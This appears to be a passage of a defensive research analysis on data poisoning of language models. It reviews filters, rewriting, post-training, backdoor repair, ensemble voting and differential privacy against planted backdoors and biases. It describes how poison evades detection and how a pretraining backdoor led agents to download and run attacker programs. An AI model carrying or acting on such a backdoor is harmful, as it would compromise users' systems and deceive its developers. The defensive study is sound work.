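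Rewriting removed almost all of the poison that depends on exact characters, but only about a third of the planted claims. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so a faithful rewrite keeps a false claim unless the rewriting model also checks whether it is true. The third kind of poison pairs a trigger with a harmful answer. Rewriting usually removed the trigger, but the harmful answer remained in 70% of the documents. The backdoor probably cannot form without the trigger, but the new model is still trained on the harmful text.

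Chlorine's effectiveness varies just as much from one organism to another. CDC's *Chlorine Disinfection Timetable* lists how long various organisms survive in warm pool water with one milligram of chlorine per litre. A dangerous strain of *E. coli* survives less than a minute, the hepatitis A virus about 16 minutes, *Giardia* about 45 minutes and *Cryptosporidium* about 15,300 minutes (more than ten days). Rewriting would likewise need a separate credit for each kind of poison, with hardly any for claims in ordinary prose.

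Even the good results may not hold against an attacker who expects rewriting. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that training on model-generated text strongly resisted existing attacks, but that adapting the poison brought success rates back up.

### Planted comments in trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether comments that survive cleaning affect models by planting their company comparisons in the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured the bias after pretraining and again after supervised fine-tuning on clean examples. The table shows how many percentage points more often a poisoned model preferred the promoted name than an unpoisoned model of the same size did, averaged over three pairs of rivals.

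| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.01% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the largest base model, cutting the poison a hundredfold (2-log removal) reduced the bias only from 19.0 to 11.2 points. The same cut removed most of the effect in the smallest model. Removing a modest amount of poison may be enough to defeat a backdoor, but the effect of a planted preference levels off at high doses, so a barrier has to remove a great deal before the bias falls much. Every dose tested affected the largest base model.

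Those doses were high in absolute terms. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% would be about 59 million tokens, roughly 140 times as much text as Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. An attacker would need an enormous number of comments to inject that much.

The planted comments also biased base models when the team removed the question-and-answer labels that had made them conspicuous, so a filter that looks for those labels would miss some effective poison.

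Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and it removed more in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the largest kept less than 15%. For comments without labels, the largest model kept no measurable effect. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the result may apply only to preferences. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite for a backdoor, which survived clean post-training and was stronger in larger models.

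## Can filters built to find poison do better?

Ordinary cleaning removes poison mostly by accident, so researchers have also built filters that look for the poison itself. Each filter assumes that some feature distinguishes poisoned documents from clean ones, such as an unusual pattern in a model's internal calculations, a word that appears too often, a suspicious meaning, or a resemblance between documents that should have little in common. The filter fails when that assumption is wrong.

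### Outliers in a model's internal representations

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers, one list at each of its layers. These lists are its internal representations, and inputs that the network treats alike have similar ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used them to find poisoned images, which carried a small mark and a false label. Their method has five steps:

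1. Train a classifier on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the representation of each from a late layer.
3. Subtract the average representation from each, and find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat this for every label, and train a new classifier on what remains.

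In symbols, with R(x) for the representation of image x, R̄ for the average and v for the direction of greatest variation:

score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The method works because the mark is a strong clue to the false label. Training amplifies the clue and so separates the poisoned images, as a group, from the clean ones. In the raw pixels, the two groups overlapped too much to separate. Tran and colleagues tested the method on a standard collection of small pictures with 5,000 images per label. As few as 250 poisoned images made a classifier mislabel about 90% of marked test images. The filter often removed all the poisoned images, and the retrained classifier mislabelled marked images about as rarely as one trained on clean data.

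According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), the method assumes that the trigger gives poisoned examples a consistent shared feature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose representations lay close to those of clean ones. Each test set held 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the researchers gave the filter the category to search. It could flag 135 images, but it found none of the poisoned ones in most tests and about half in its best test.

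Pretraining adds further difficulties. The method filters the examples under each label separately, as does the version for code models in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), but web documents have no labels, so a developer would have to group them another way, perhaps by topic. The developer would also have to pretrain the model twice, or trust that a small stand-in model reveals the same outliers. Finally, the developer would have to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the filter removes 1.5 times that number from each group.

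Poison is also much rarer in a web corpus. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the examples and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the proof requires the two groups' averages to be about 11σ apart. If 4,000 documents in 10 billion are poisoned, the required distance is nearly 3,900σ. If sorting by topic put all the poison into one set of a million documents, the distance would fall to about 39σ. The filter may also succeed at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

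*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods, activation clustering and SPECTRE, which also look for poisoned groups in learned representations. SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which are estimates that a small amount of corrupted data cannot easily distort.

### Word counts, judges and rankings

A word-frequency filter, which doesn't need a trained model, divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a trusted reference dataset and flags examples containing words with unusually high ratios. This assumes that the poison overuses some word, such as a trigger, and that the reference dataset is clean and otherwise similar. On the open web, the filter would also flag examples containing the names of new products and little-known people.

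A language-model judge reads each example and decides whether to remove it. This assumes that poison looks wrong to a careful reader, at least one who knows what to look for. The computation required is a problem for large corpora. Training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so a judge as large as the new model would add about a third to the computation needed for pretraining. A smaller judge would need less but might miss more poison.

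TraceGuard, the newest of these methods, filters collections of images paired with text. Its designers reason that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples push training in the same direction, so they must have something in common. The filter looks for such common features without training the model it protects:

1. Public software converts every image and every text into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists.
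2. The filter calculates six measures for each pair. One shows whether similar images have similar texts, another how often a phrase from the text recurs in the collection, and another whether the text would fit better without a certain phrase.
3. It combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the top 10%.
4. It chooses a cutoff that separates pairs with high counts from the rest, so the defender need not know how much poison there is.
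5. It checks whether the suspicious pairs share a phrase that is rare elsewhere. If they do, it can select every pair containing that phrase instead.

Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean examples. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean examples. TraceGuard's poison removal equals about 1.8-log, almost all of it net, compared with a net removal of only 0.12-log for the ordinary filters that Graf and colleagues tested.

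High recall, the share of all poison that a filter catches, did not always stop the attack. In one configuration, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to under 2%, so the 9% that TraceGuard missed had been enough for the attack to work. For another attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at every tested poisoning rate below 5%. When an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of a third kind of poison, recall fell to 13%. TraceGuard also removed between 5% and 20% of collections that contained no poison.

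Only one of its six measures, phrase frequency, works on text alone, because the others compare text with images. Li and colleagues measured its running time on up to about 600,000 examples, and a corpus of 10 billion documents is more than 16,000 times larger. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of examples, so size may be less of an obstacle than the low share of poison. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these filters on a whole text pretraining corpus.

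### A fine-tuning poison that survived every filter

*Phantom Transfer* describes the most thorough test of such filters on text. The researchers first confirmed that their filters worked on cruder poison. When a backdoor's trigger was a conspicuous made-up word, both the word-frequency filter and the judge caught every poisoned example, and the word-frequency filter flagged no clean ones. The word-frequency filter missed all of a subtler poison based on Israeli dishes, but a judge given a description of the attack caught all of it.

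The researchers then tried a poison that makes a model favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The poisoned examples were short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as a temperature conversion, and did not openly refer to the target. The researchers asked each fine-tuned model, in 50 different ways, to name its favourite country, leader or religion, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

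The paper's eleven defences include a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. For the strongest versions, the defender already knew the attack. The informed judge received a full description of the attack, including its target. The informed word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and a classifier was trained on real examples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, named the target after training on the filtered data.

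| Defence | United Kingdom | Reagan | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 36% | 78% | 66% | 59% |
| Informed word-frequency filter | 34% | 84% | 68% | 57% |
| Informed judge | 32% | 68% | 46% | 55% |
| Rewriting every answer | 52% | 24% | 32% | 22% |
| Activation clustering | 30% | 64% | 56% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 78% | 72% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 82% | 56% | 57% |
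| Classifier trained on the poison | 36% | 56% | 34% | 0% |

With only 50 questions per result, small differences mean little. Rewriting had the most consistent effect, but it did not reduce the preference for the United Kingdom. The classifier stopped one of the four attacks. Although it had been trained on the poison to sort examples into five classes, clean and one for each target, it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

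The word-frequency filters and judges caught at most 5.8% of the poison, a removal of about 0.03 log. The judge that was given no description of the attack caught no more than 1.2%, but it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. If those rates held in a mixture of clean and poisoned data, filtering with this judge would slightly raise the share of poison, because it would remove a larger fraction of the clean data than of the poison.

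These results are weaker evidence against some filters than others. The datasets in the main tests consisted entirely of poison, so spectral signatures and similar methods had no clean majority to compare it with. They were bound to struggle, and might do better in a corpus with a little poison. A judge checks each example against a description and doesn't need a clean majority, so its failure is stronger evidence. In another experiment, the researchers mixed 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 that planted a triggered preference. This backdoor also survived the informed judge and rewriting.

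The strength of this poison depended on its share of the data, whereas the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining depended on the number of poisoned examples. An outsider could poison only a far smaller share of a web corpus, and nobody has shown that the hidden preference forms at such low shares. For now, Phantom Transfer is mainly a warning about fine-tuning data from an untrusted supplier.

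*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) found that a smaller share of poison was also hard to detect. It studied a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public. The study added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones, which made the model reveal other contributors' questions. One model reproduced 8.4% of them almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without the poison.

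Furukawa and Oprea tested three programs that detect unusual text and a language-model judge. They applied each program to the questions, the answers and both together, and set it to flag the most unusual 2%. The best result was an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poison, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The winning detector had a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%, so it left 61 of every 100 poisoned examples in the data, about a 0.2-log removal. Five of the ten combinations of method and text found no poison, and the judge found 4.1%. The poisoned examples were well-written questions and answers on the right subject, so they were not unusual by the detectors' measures. The judge's instructions covered quality, safety and privacy but did not describe this attack. An informed judge might have done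 better, though in Phantom Transfer a description of the attack raised the share of poisoned examples the judge caught by only a few percentage points.

### When the planted behaviour is not in the text

Some poison gets past a filter that searches for the planted behaviour, because the behaviour never appears in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt using poison texts that contained neither the prompt nor the response. They intended the method as a defence, so that a publisher could add such texts to a dataset and later test whether someone else's model had trained on it.

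They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. This was true of all the tokens for the largest model, 80% for the middle one and 20% for the smallest. Further training on a billion clean tokens did not change these figures.

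This test is easier to pass than one that measures attack success rate, because a model can rank a token among its top 20 and still output a different one. But chance cannot explain the result, since a token chosen at random from a vocabulary of about 49,000 would be in the top 20 about once in 2,500 attempts.

Searching the corpus for a suspicious instruction or response would therefore miss this poison. A quality filter would catch it, because the texts were strings of unrelated words. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a standard quality classifier on the poison, and it rated every text as low quality. The researchers also inserted the texts repeatedly, and deduplication would remove the copies. They left disguising the texts to future work.

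So far, poisons that filters cannot recognise have worked in fine-tuning, where they made up about 1% of the data or more. The poisons that work at the tiny shares possible in pretraining have mostly contained gibberish or another conspicuous pattern. Nobody has proved that a poison cannot both evade filters and work at such tiny shares, so a developer cannot rely on this limitation for lasting protection.

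### A filter for ten billion documents

Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents, about as many as the Olmo 3 team had after deduplication, and 4,000 of them are poison. Suppose also that a filter catches 99.4% of the poison documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would remove 3,976 poison documents and leave 24, a 2.2-log removal. It would also discard about 10 million clean documents.

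Only about one flagged document in 2,500 would be poison, so a flag alone would not justify accusing a publisher of an attack. No staff could check all 10 million flagged documents by hand, but the developer could discard them unchecked. Losing 0.1% of the corpus would hardly affect the model, and ordinary cleaning discards far more. Even a filter that wrongly flagged 5% of clean documents might be acceptable in pretraining. Replacing the discarded documents would also be safe in this case, since 10 million new ones from the same web would contain only about four poison documents, and the filter would probably catch those too.

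Removing the discarded documents could still do harm if most of them were one kind of text. Ten million documents of a few hundred tokens each contain several times as much text as the 0.3 billion tokens of Irish in the TildeOpen corpus. A filter that flagged a rare language as anomalous could remove most of the text in that language without exceeding an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Recall matters much more than false positives, as the next table shows for the same 4,000 poison documents.

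| Recall | Poison documents left | Log removal |
|---|---|---|
| 38.8% (the best detector in the crowdsourcing study) | 2,448 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 400 | 1.0 |
| 97.5% | 100 | 1.6 |
| 99.4% | 24 | 2.2 |

If an attacker planted 4,000 poisoned documents, a filter that caught 90% of them would leave 400, more than the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter that caught 97.5% would leave 100, which was never enough in those experiments. If the attacker planted 40,000, a filter that caught 99.4% would still leave 240.

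A developer can estimate the false-positive rate by running the filter on text known to be clean. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires counting the poison documents the filter missed, which nobody has identified. If a filter flags 50 real poison documents, its recall is 100% if the data contained only 50 and about 1% if it contained 4,000.

The best available substitute is a challenge test like those for water filters. The developer adds known poison documents to a copy of the corpus and counts how many the filter catches. If it catches all of 500, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.4% of poison of that kind, but the result does not apply to other kinds. The word-frequency filters in Phantom Transfer caught 100% of the documents carrying a crude backdoor but only about 4% to 5% of those carrying hidden preferences. At that rate, they would miss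 about 3,800 of 4,000 hidden-preference documents.

### Why it is easier to filter out a topic

Developers can already change what a model learns by filtering a large corpus for a specific purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on related subjects. They then used a simple search to find and remove every training document with at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. For a later stage of training, they also tried removing fewer documents by using a classifier to check the flagged ones and restore those it classified as harmless. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, some labelled by experts.

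The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a standard test of the unwanted knowledge, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But they could still use information on that subject when it appeared in the prompt.

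This worked partly because a text can hardly teach virology without using its vocabulary, and people who write such texts have no reason to hide the subject from a filter. A poison document, however, can be about anything, and its author may have tested it against the filter. O'Brien and colleagues also had thousands of examples of what they wanted to remove, whereas a developer looking for an unknown backdoor has none.

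A topic filter can also miss more documents and still work. If 300 million tokens of biology text did not restore the missing knowledge, a few hundred overlooked documents would probably not have mattered much. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens, roughly 1/700 as much text. The two experiments measured different things at different stages of training, but they suggest that a poison filter needs much higher recall than a topic filter.

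Topic filtering appears to work less well for broad habits of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite other teams' models that were trained on data without toxic text and were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not broad habits. By this reasoning, a backdoor is more like precise knowledge and should disappear if a filter finds all of its documents. A planted opinion may be more like a habit, because honest pages can also support it and would remain after filtering.

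O'Brien and colleagues could also check whether their filtering had worked by asking the finished models biology questions. A developer who filters for backdoors has no comparable test, because the question would have to contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

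## Can training be arranged so that poison has no lasting effect?

A poison document that gets past every filter does harm only if it changes the model. Ultraviolet light in a water plant leaves *Cryptosporidium* in the water but makes it unable to infect anyone, and training might similarly leave poison in the data but keep it from having a lasting effect. A developer could rely on the clean training stages that follow pretraining, repair the finished model, or change pretraining itself so that a few documents cannot determine the model's behavior.

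### Does clean post-training remove a backdoor?

Every assistant goes through post-training anyway, and developers can check post-training data far more closely than a web crawl. Early evidence that post-training removes backdoors was mixed. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a backdoor planted in fine-tuning could survive later safety training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pointed out that the *Sleeper Agents* experiment used large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an outsider might be unable to supply, so they poisoned the pretraining data instead.

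In one study, researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. These three made the models produce gibberish, repeat their prompts or make biased comparisons. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the text was poison. The fourth attack, which aimed to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. Safety training targets that behaviour most directly.

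*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested a more dangerous behaviour and longer post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They used about 144,000 clean examples for supervised fine-tuning, followed by clean preference tuning and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent would issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

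The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which can occur in a user's own request. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after all post-training, when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

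| Parameters | File path with company name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts makes sense for a widely used agent, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. In a single attempt, the largest agent issued the command 50.9% of the time for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string. If that 1.8% applied equally to every prompt, 32 attempts would produce a success on about 44% of prompts, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The rare string must therefore work fairly often on a few prompts and almost never on the rest.

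The attack's success rate with the file path rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning taught the model the chat format and how to respond with commands, including the planted one, so the increase does not show that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then barely changed the success rate. The poisoned models also performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so testing their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

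With less poison, the backdoor was much weaker. For the rare string and the largest model, one run with 0.1% poison, or roughly 500,000 documents, ended with the model issuing the command on 20.0% of triggered prompts. The figure was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The researchers attribute the higher figure for 2,500 documents to chance, because each figure comes from a single random seed. Even so, the model with 2,500 poison documents issued the command on 14 of 1,000 triggered prompts and on none of the same tasks without the trigger. All five runs with 250 documents ended at zero. These results cannot show whether post-training removed a weak backdoor or pretraining never created one.

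Clean post-training works in some cases. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the supervised fine-tuning data created a backdoor that succeeded on more than 90% of triggered prompts. Clean preference tuning then deactivated it in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Clean fine-tuning also removed most of the company preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted in pretraining.

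One possible explanation is that clean training removes a planted behaviour when its examples cover the same situation and show a different response. Safety training provides such examples for harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues provided them for their language switch by using German questions with English answers. The agents' clean data presumably contained no examples of the trigger followed by a harmless command. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. But if it is right, post-training is least reliable against backdoors the developer has not thought of, and a cautious regulator would give it no general removal credit.

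### Repairing the finished model

A developer who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it directly. Three common methods need no knowledge of the trigger:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor.
- Pruning sets some parameters to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them and ordinary abilities do not. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tests a version that zeroes the smallest half of the parameters added by LoRA fine-tuning.
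- Consistency training penalises large changes in the model's internal representations from one layer to the next, on the assumption that a trigger causes such changes.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), Kim, Lampos and Drayson compared five methods on two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They used fine-tuning to plant six backdoors, each in a separate copy of the model. One method, BD-VAX, plants more backdoors in copies of the suspect model to find which components they alter, then suppresses those components in the suspect model and fine-tunes it. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. A negative capability loss means test scores improved.

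| Method | Must know the trigger? | Attack success, Gemma / Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 99.5% / 99.1% | |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% |
| Consistency training (CROW) | No | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning with the trigger added to prompts | Yes | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% |
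| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

Consistency training worked well on Gemma and poorly on Qwen, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a method will work on another. The EPA tests bag filters product by product for the same reason. On Gemma, consistency training also raised the share of harmful responses by about 20 percentage points. The averages also hide large differences between backdoors. For example, most methods hardly affected one that made the model refuse ordinary requests.

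Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, compares the model's average internal representations with and without the trigger. It treats the difference as the direction in which the backdoor acts, and edits the parameters so that the edited layers can no longer add anything in that direction. This direction partly overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing it without further precautions raised harmful responses by 14 points. Protecting four directions linked to refusal, as NEEDLE does, reduced the increase to about 6 points. But NEEDLE can be used only after someone has identified the trigger.

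Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a possible way around this requirement in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted harmless backdoors in several models and then taught each model to ignore one trigger by showing it that trigger followed by normal text. This often disabled other backdoors as well. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. A control run on about 84 million tokens of clean text, with no triggers, removed none of the backdoors.

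The effect extended to backdoors from real pretraining. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, had planted harmless triggers for switching to French and German. Removing either one from the 8-billion-parameter version also removed the other. Bouger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers plant decoy backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor.

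Decoys may not help against the poisoned agents described above. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, and the agents' planted command was also a fixed string. All the planted triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore phrases of that form, which would not protect them against a trigger that is a file path. Decoys could still serve as a challenge test, like the plastic microspheres used to test water filters. A developer could plant known triggers before post-training and measure how many survive, although the result would apply only to similar backdoors.

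### What a repair costs a clean model

A developer who cannot tell which models are poisoned may have to repair all of them, so the cost to a clean model matters as much as the cost to a poisoned one. Xu and colleagues argue that published tests rarely measure it. Researchers usually report this difference:

reported cost = accuracy of the poisoned model before repair − its accuracy after repair

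Xu and colleagues also train a twin with the same settings and random seed but with no poison, or too little to create a backdoor, and put it through the same repair:

cost to the clean twin = accuracy of the twin before repair − its accuracy after repair

The reported loss of accuracy from a repair can be misleading because it depends on how accurate the poisoned model was beforehand. Three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, use a training schedule that never lowers the learning rate, which leaves the models under-trained. Repairing such a model by fine-tuning therefore raises its accuracy instead of lowering it.

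For one of these attacks, three repair methods improved even the clean twin's score, by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues changed only the training schedule, the same repairs lowered the twin's score by 0.78 points. Of the 48 papers on defences that they read in full, two relied mainly on results from the under-trained models to claim that repair doesn't reduce performance.

The error can also go the other way. For a standard attack, a method called SAU had a reported cost of 1.39 points but cost the clean twin 2.70 points. If p is the probability that a model is poisoned, the expected cost of repairing it is:

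expected cost = (1 − p) × cost to a clean model + p × reported cost

At p = 1%, SAU would cause an average loss of about 2.69 points, nearly twice the published figure. Fine-tuning would cause a loss of only about 0.14 points, since the clean twin lost 0.13 points when fine-tuned.

Xu and colleagues drew their conclusions from image classifiers. Kim and colleagues studied language models, but they compared each repaired model only with its poisoned version, so the capability losses they measured may not apply to a clean model. The small improvements after fine-tuning in their table could come from the extra training rather than from removing the backdoor.

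### Splitting the data and taking a vote

None of these repairs guarantees anything about an unknown backdoor. A certified defence does, because it comes with a proof that a stated amount of poison cannot change a particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one for image classifiers. It has three steps:

1. Divide the training examples into separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself.
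2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all the models and choose the answer with the most votes.

Each poison document is in only one part, so it can affect only one model. In the worst case, it makes that model switch its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. The leader loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, which reduces the margin by two. An answer is therefore safe from k poison documents if

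votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > 2k

With 250 poison documents, the leading answer must win by more than 500 votes. This takes at least 501 separately trained models, even if they all agree. If 80% of the models choose one answer and 20% another, the margin is 60% of the votes, and the developer needs about 835 models.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data. The defender does not need to know the trigger, because the models vote on the input with any trigger included. The defender also does not need to recognise poisoned documents, but does have to assume a maximum number of them, just as a water utility has to estimate the contamination of its source.

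The proof is very conservative because it assumes that a single poison document can completely control the model trained on its part of the data. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poison documents never produced a backdoor.

### Why voting suits small classifiers

Splitting the data works best when a model can learn the task from a small part of it. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Photographs are harder to classify, so a model needs more of them, and the developer cannot split the data into as many useful parts.

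Language models need far more data. If a developer split Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens into 501 parts, each would contain about 11.8 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 590 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The total training cost need not rise, because each model reads only its own part. But hundreds of weak models voting together do not perform as well as one strong model. To give each model as much text as Olmo 3 had, the developer would need about 3,000 trillion different tokens, more than twelve times the 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection mentioned earlier.

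Generating text adds two more problems. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and each choice affects the tokens after it. So two models may give the same advice in different words and split the vote. All the models must also run for every answer, which multiplies the computation needed to serve users.

Later work has improved the method, but possibly not by enough. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting each example contribute to several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit to such improvements. If the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to do a task well, and the dataset contains N, the most poison any defence can withstand should be roughly proportional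 to N/n. If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting with the most efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and large gains would have to come from models that learn from less data.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the guarantee to generated text. They distinguish between proving that no token of an answer can change and proving that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. The second is often easier to prove because it allows harmless changes in wording.

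The paper's largest test used an ensemble of 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on a different part of a set of 50,000 examples of agents using software tools. For at least half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change 249 or more examples to make the ensemble choose a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this fine-tuning. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but not the extra computation.

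The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could be in every copy, and voting would not remove it. Free-form text was also harder to protect than tool calls. With 20 models trained on preference data, the best method Ghitu and Wicker tested guaranteed, on average, only about the first eight tokens of an answer against one changed example.

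Voting may help even when the proof does not apply. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than 20 voters can provably withstand. Attack success reached 48.9% for a single model but at most 5.7% for the ensemble. Each voter saw the same share of poison as the single model but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share, although training on less data may also have weakened the attack.

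The same reasoning suggests a less demanding version for pretraining, which is this analysis's own untested proposal. If a developer split a corpus at random into ten parts and trained one voter on each, 250 poison documents would leave about 25 in each part, well below the 100 that never worked. An attacker would need about ten times as many documents to poison most of the voters, so the split would provide roughly 1-log removal against a simple backdoor. It would not provide this benefit against a planted opinion if the effect depends on the share of poison, because random splitting leaves that share unchanged. Each voter would also have only a tenth of the text to learn from.

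### Changing the order or influence of documents

A developer who wants a single model could train on the least trusted sources first and the most trusted last. This would probably help only a little, since Souly and colleagues found that clean training after the poison weakened a backdoor slowly. The developer would also need to know which sources are risky. Shuffling the documents would not help, because the poison in these experiments worked when the researchers scattered it at random.

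Many developers already finish pretraining on selected, high-quality text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did not include such a stage and describes the effect of one on poison as unknown. Bouger and colleagues' clean control does not answer the question either, because Olmo 3's selected stage of 100 billion tokens is about 1,200 times as long. If the last text has extra influence, its sources need the strongest protection, because any poison in them would have that influence too.

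Mixing clean examples with suspect ones does not replace training on clean data afterwards. In fine-tuning tests by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data to a poisoned set raised the backdoor's success rate in a Gemma model from 0% to 98.7%.

Another approach limits how much any one piece of text can change the model. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model whose entire pretraining used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of individual examples. During training, software calculates the parameter change that each example calls for and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined changes. For any possible outcome of training, the resulting guarantee is:

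probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

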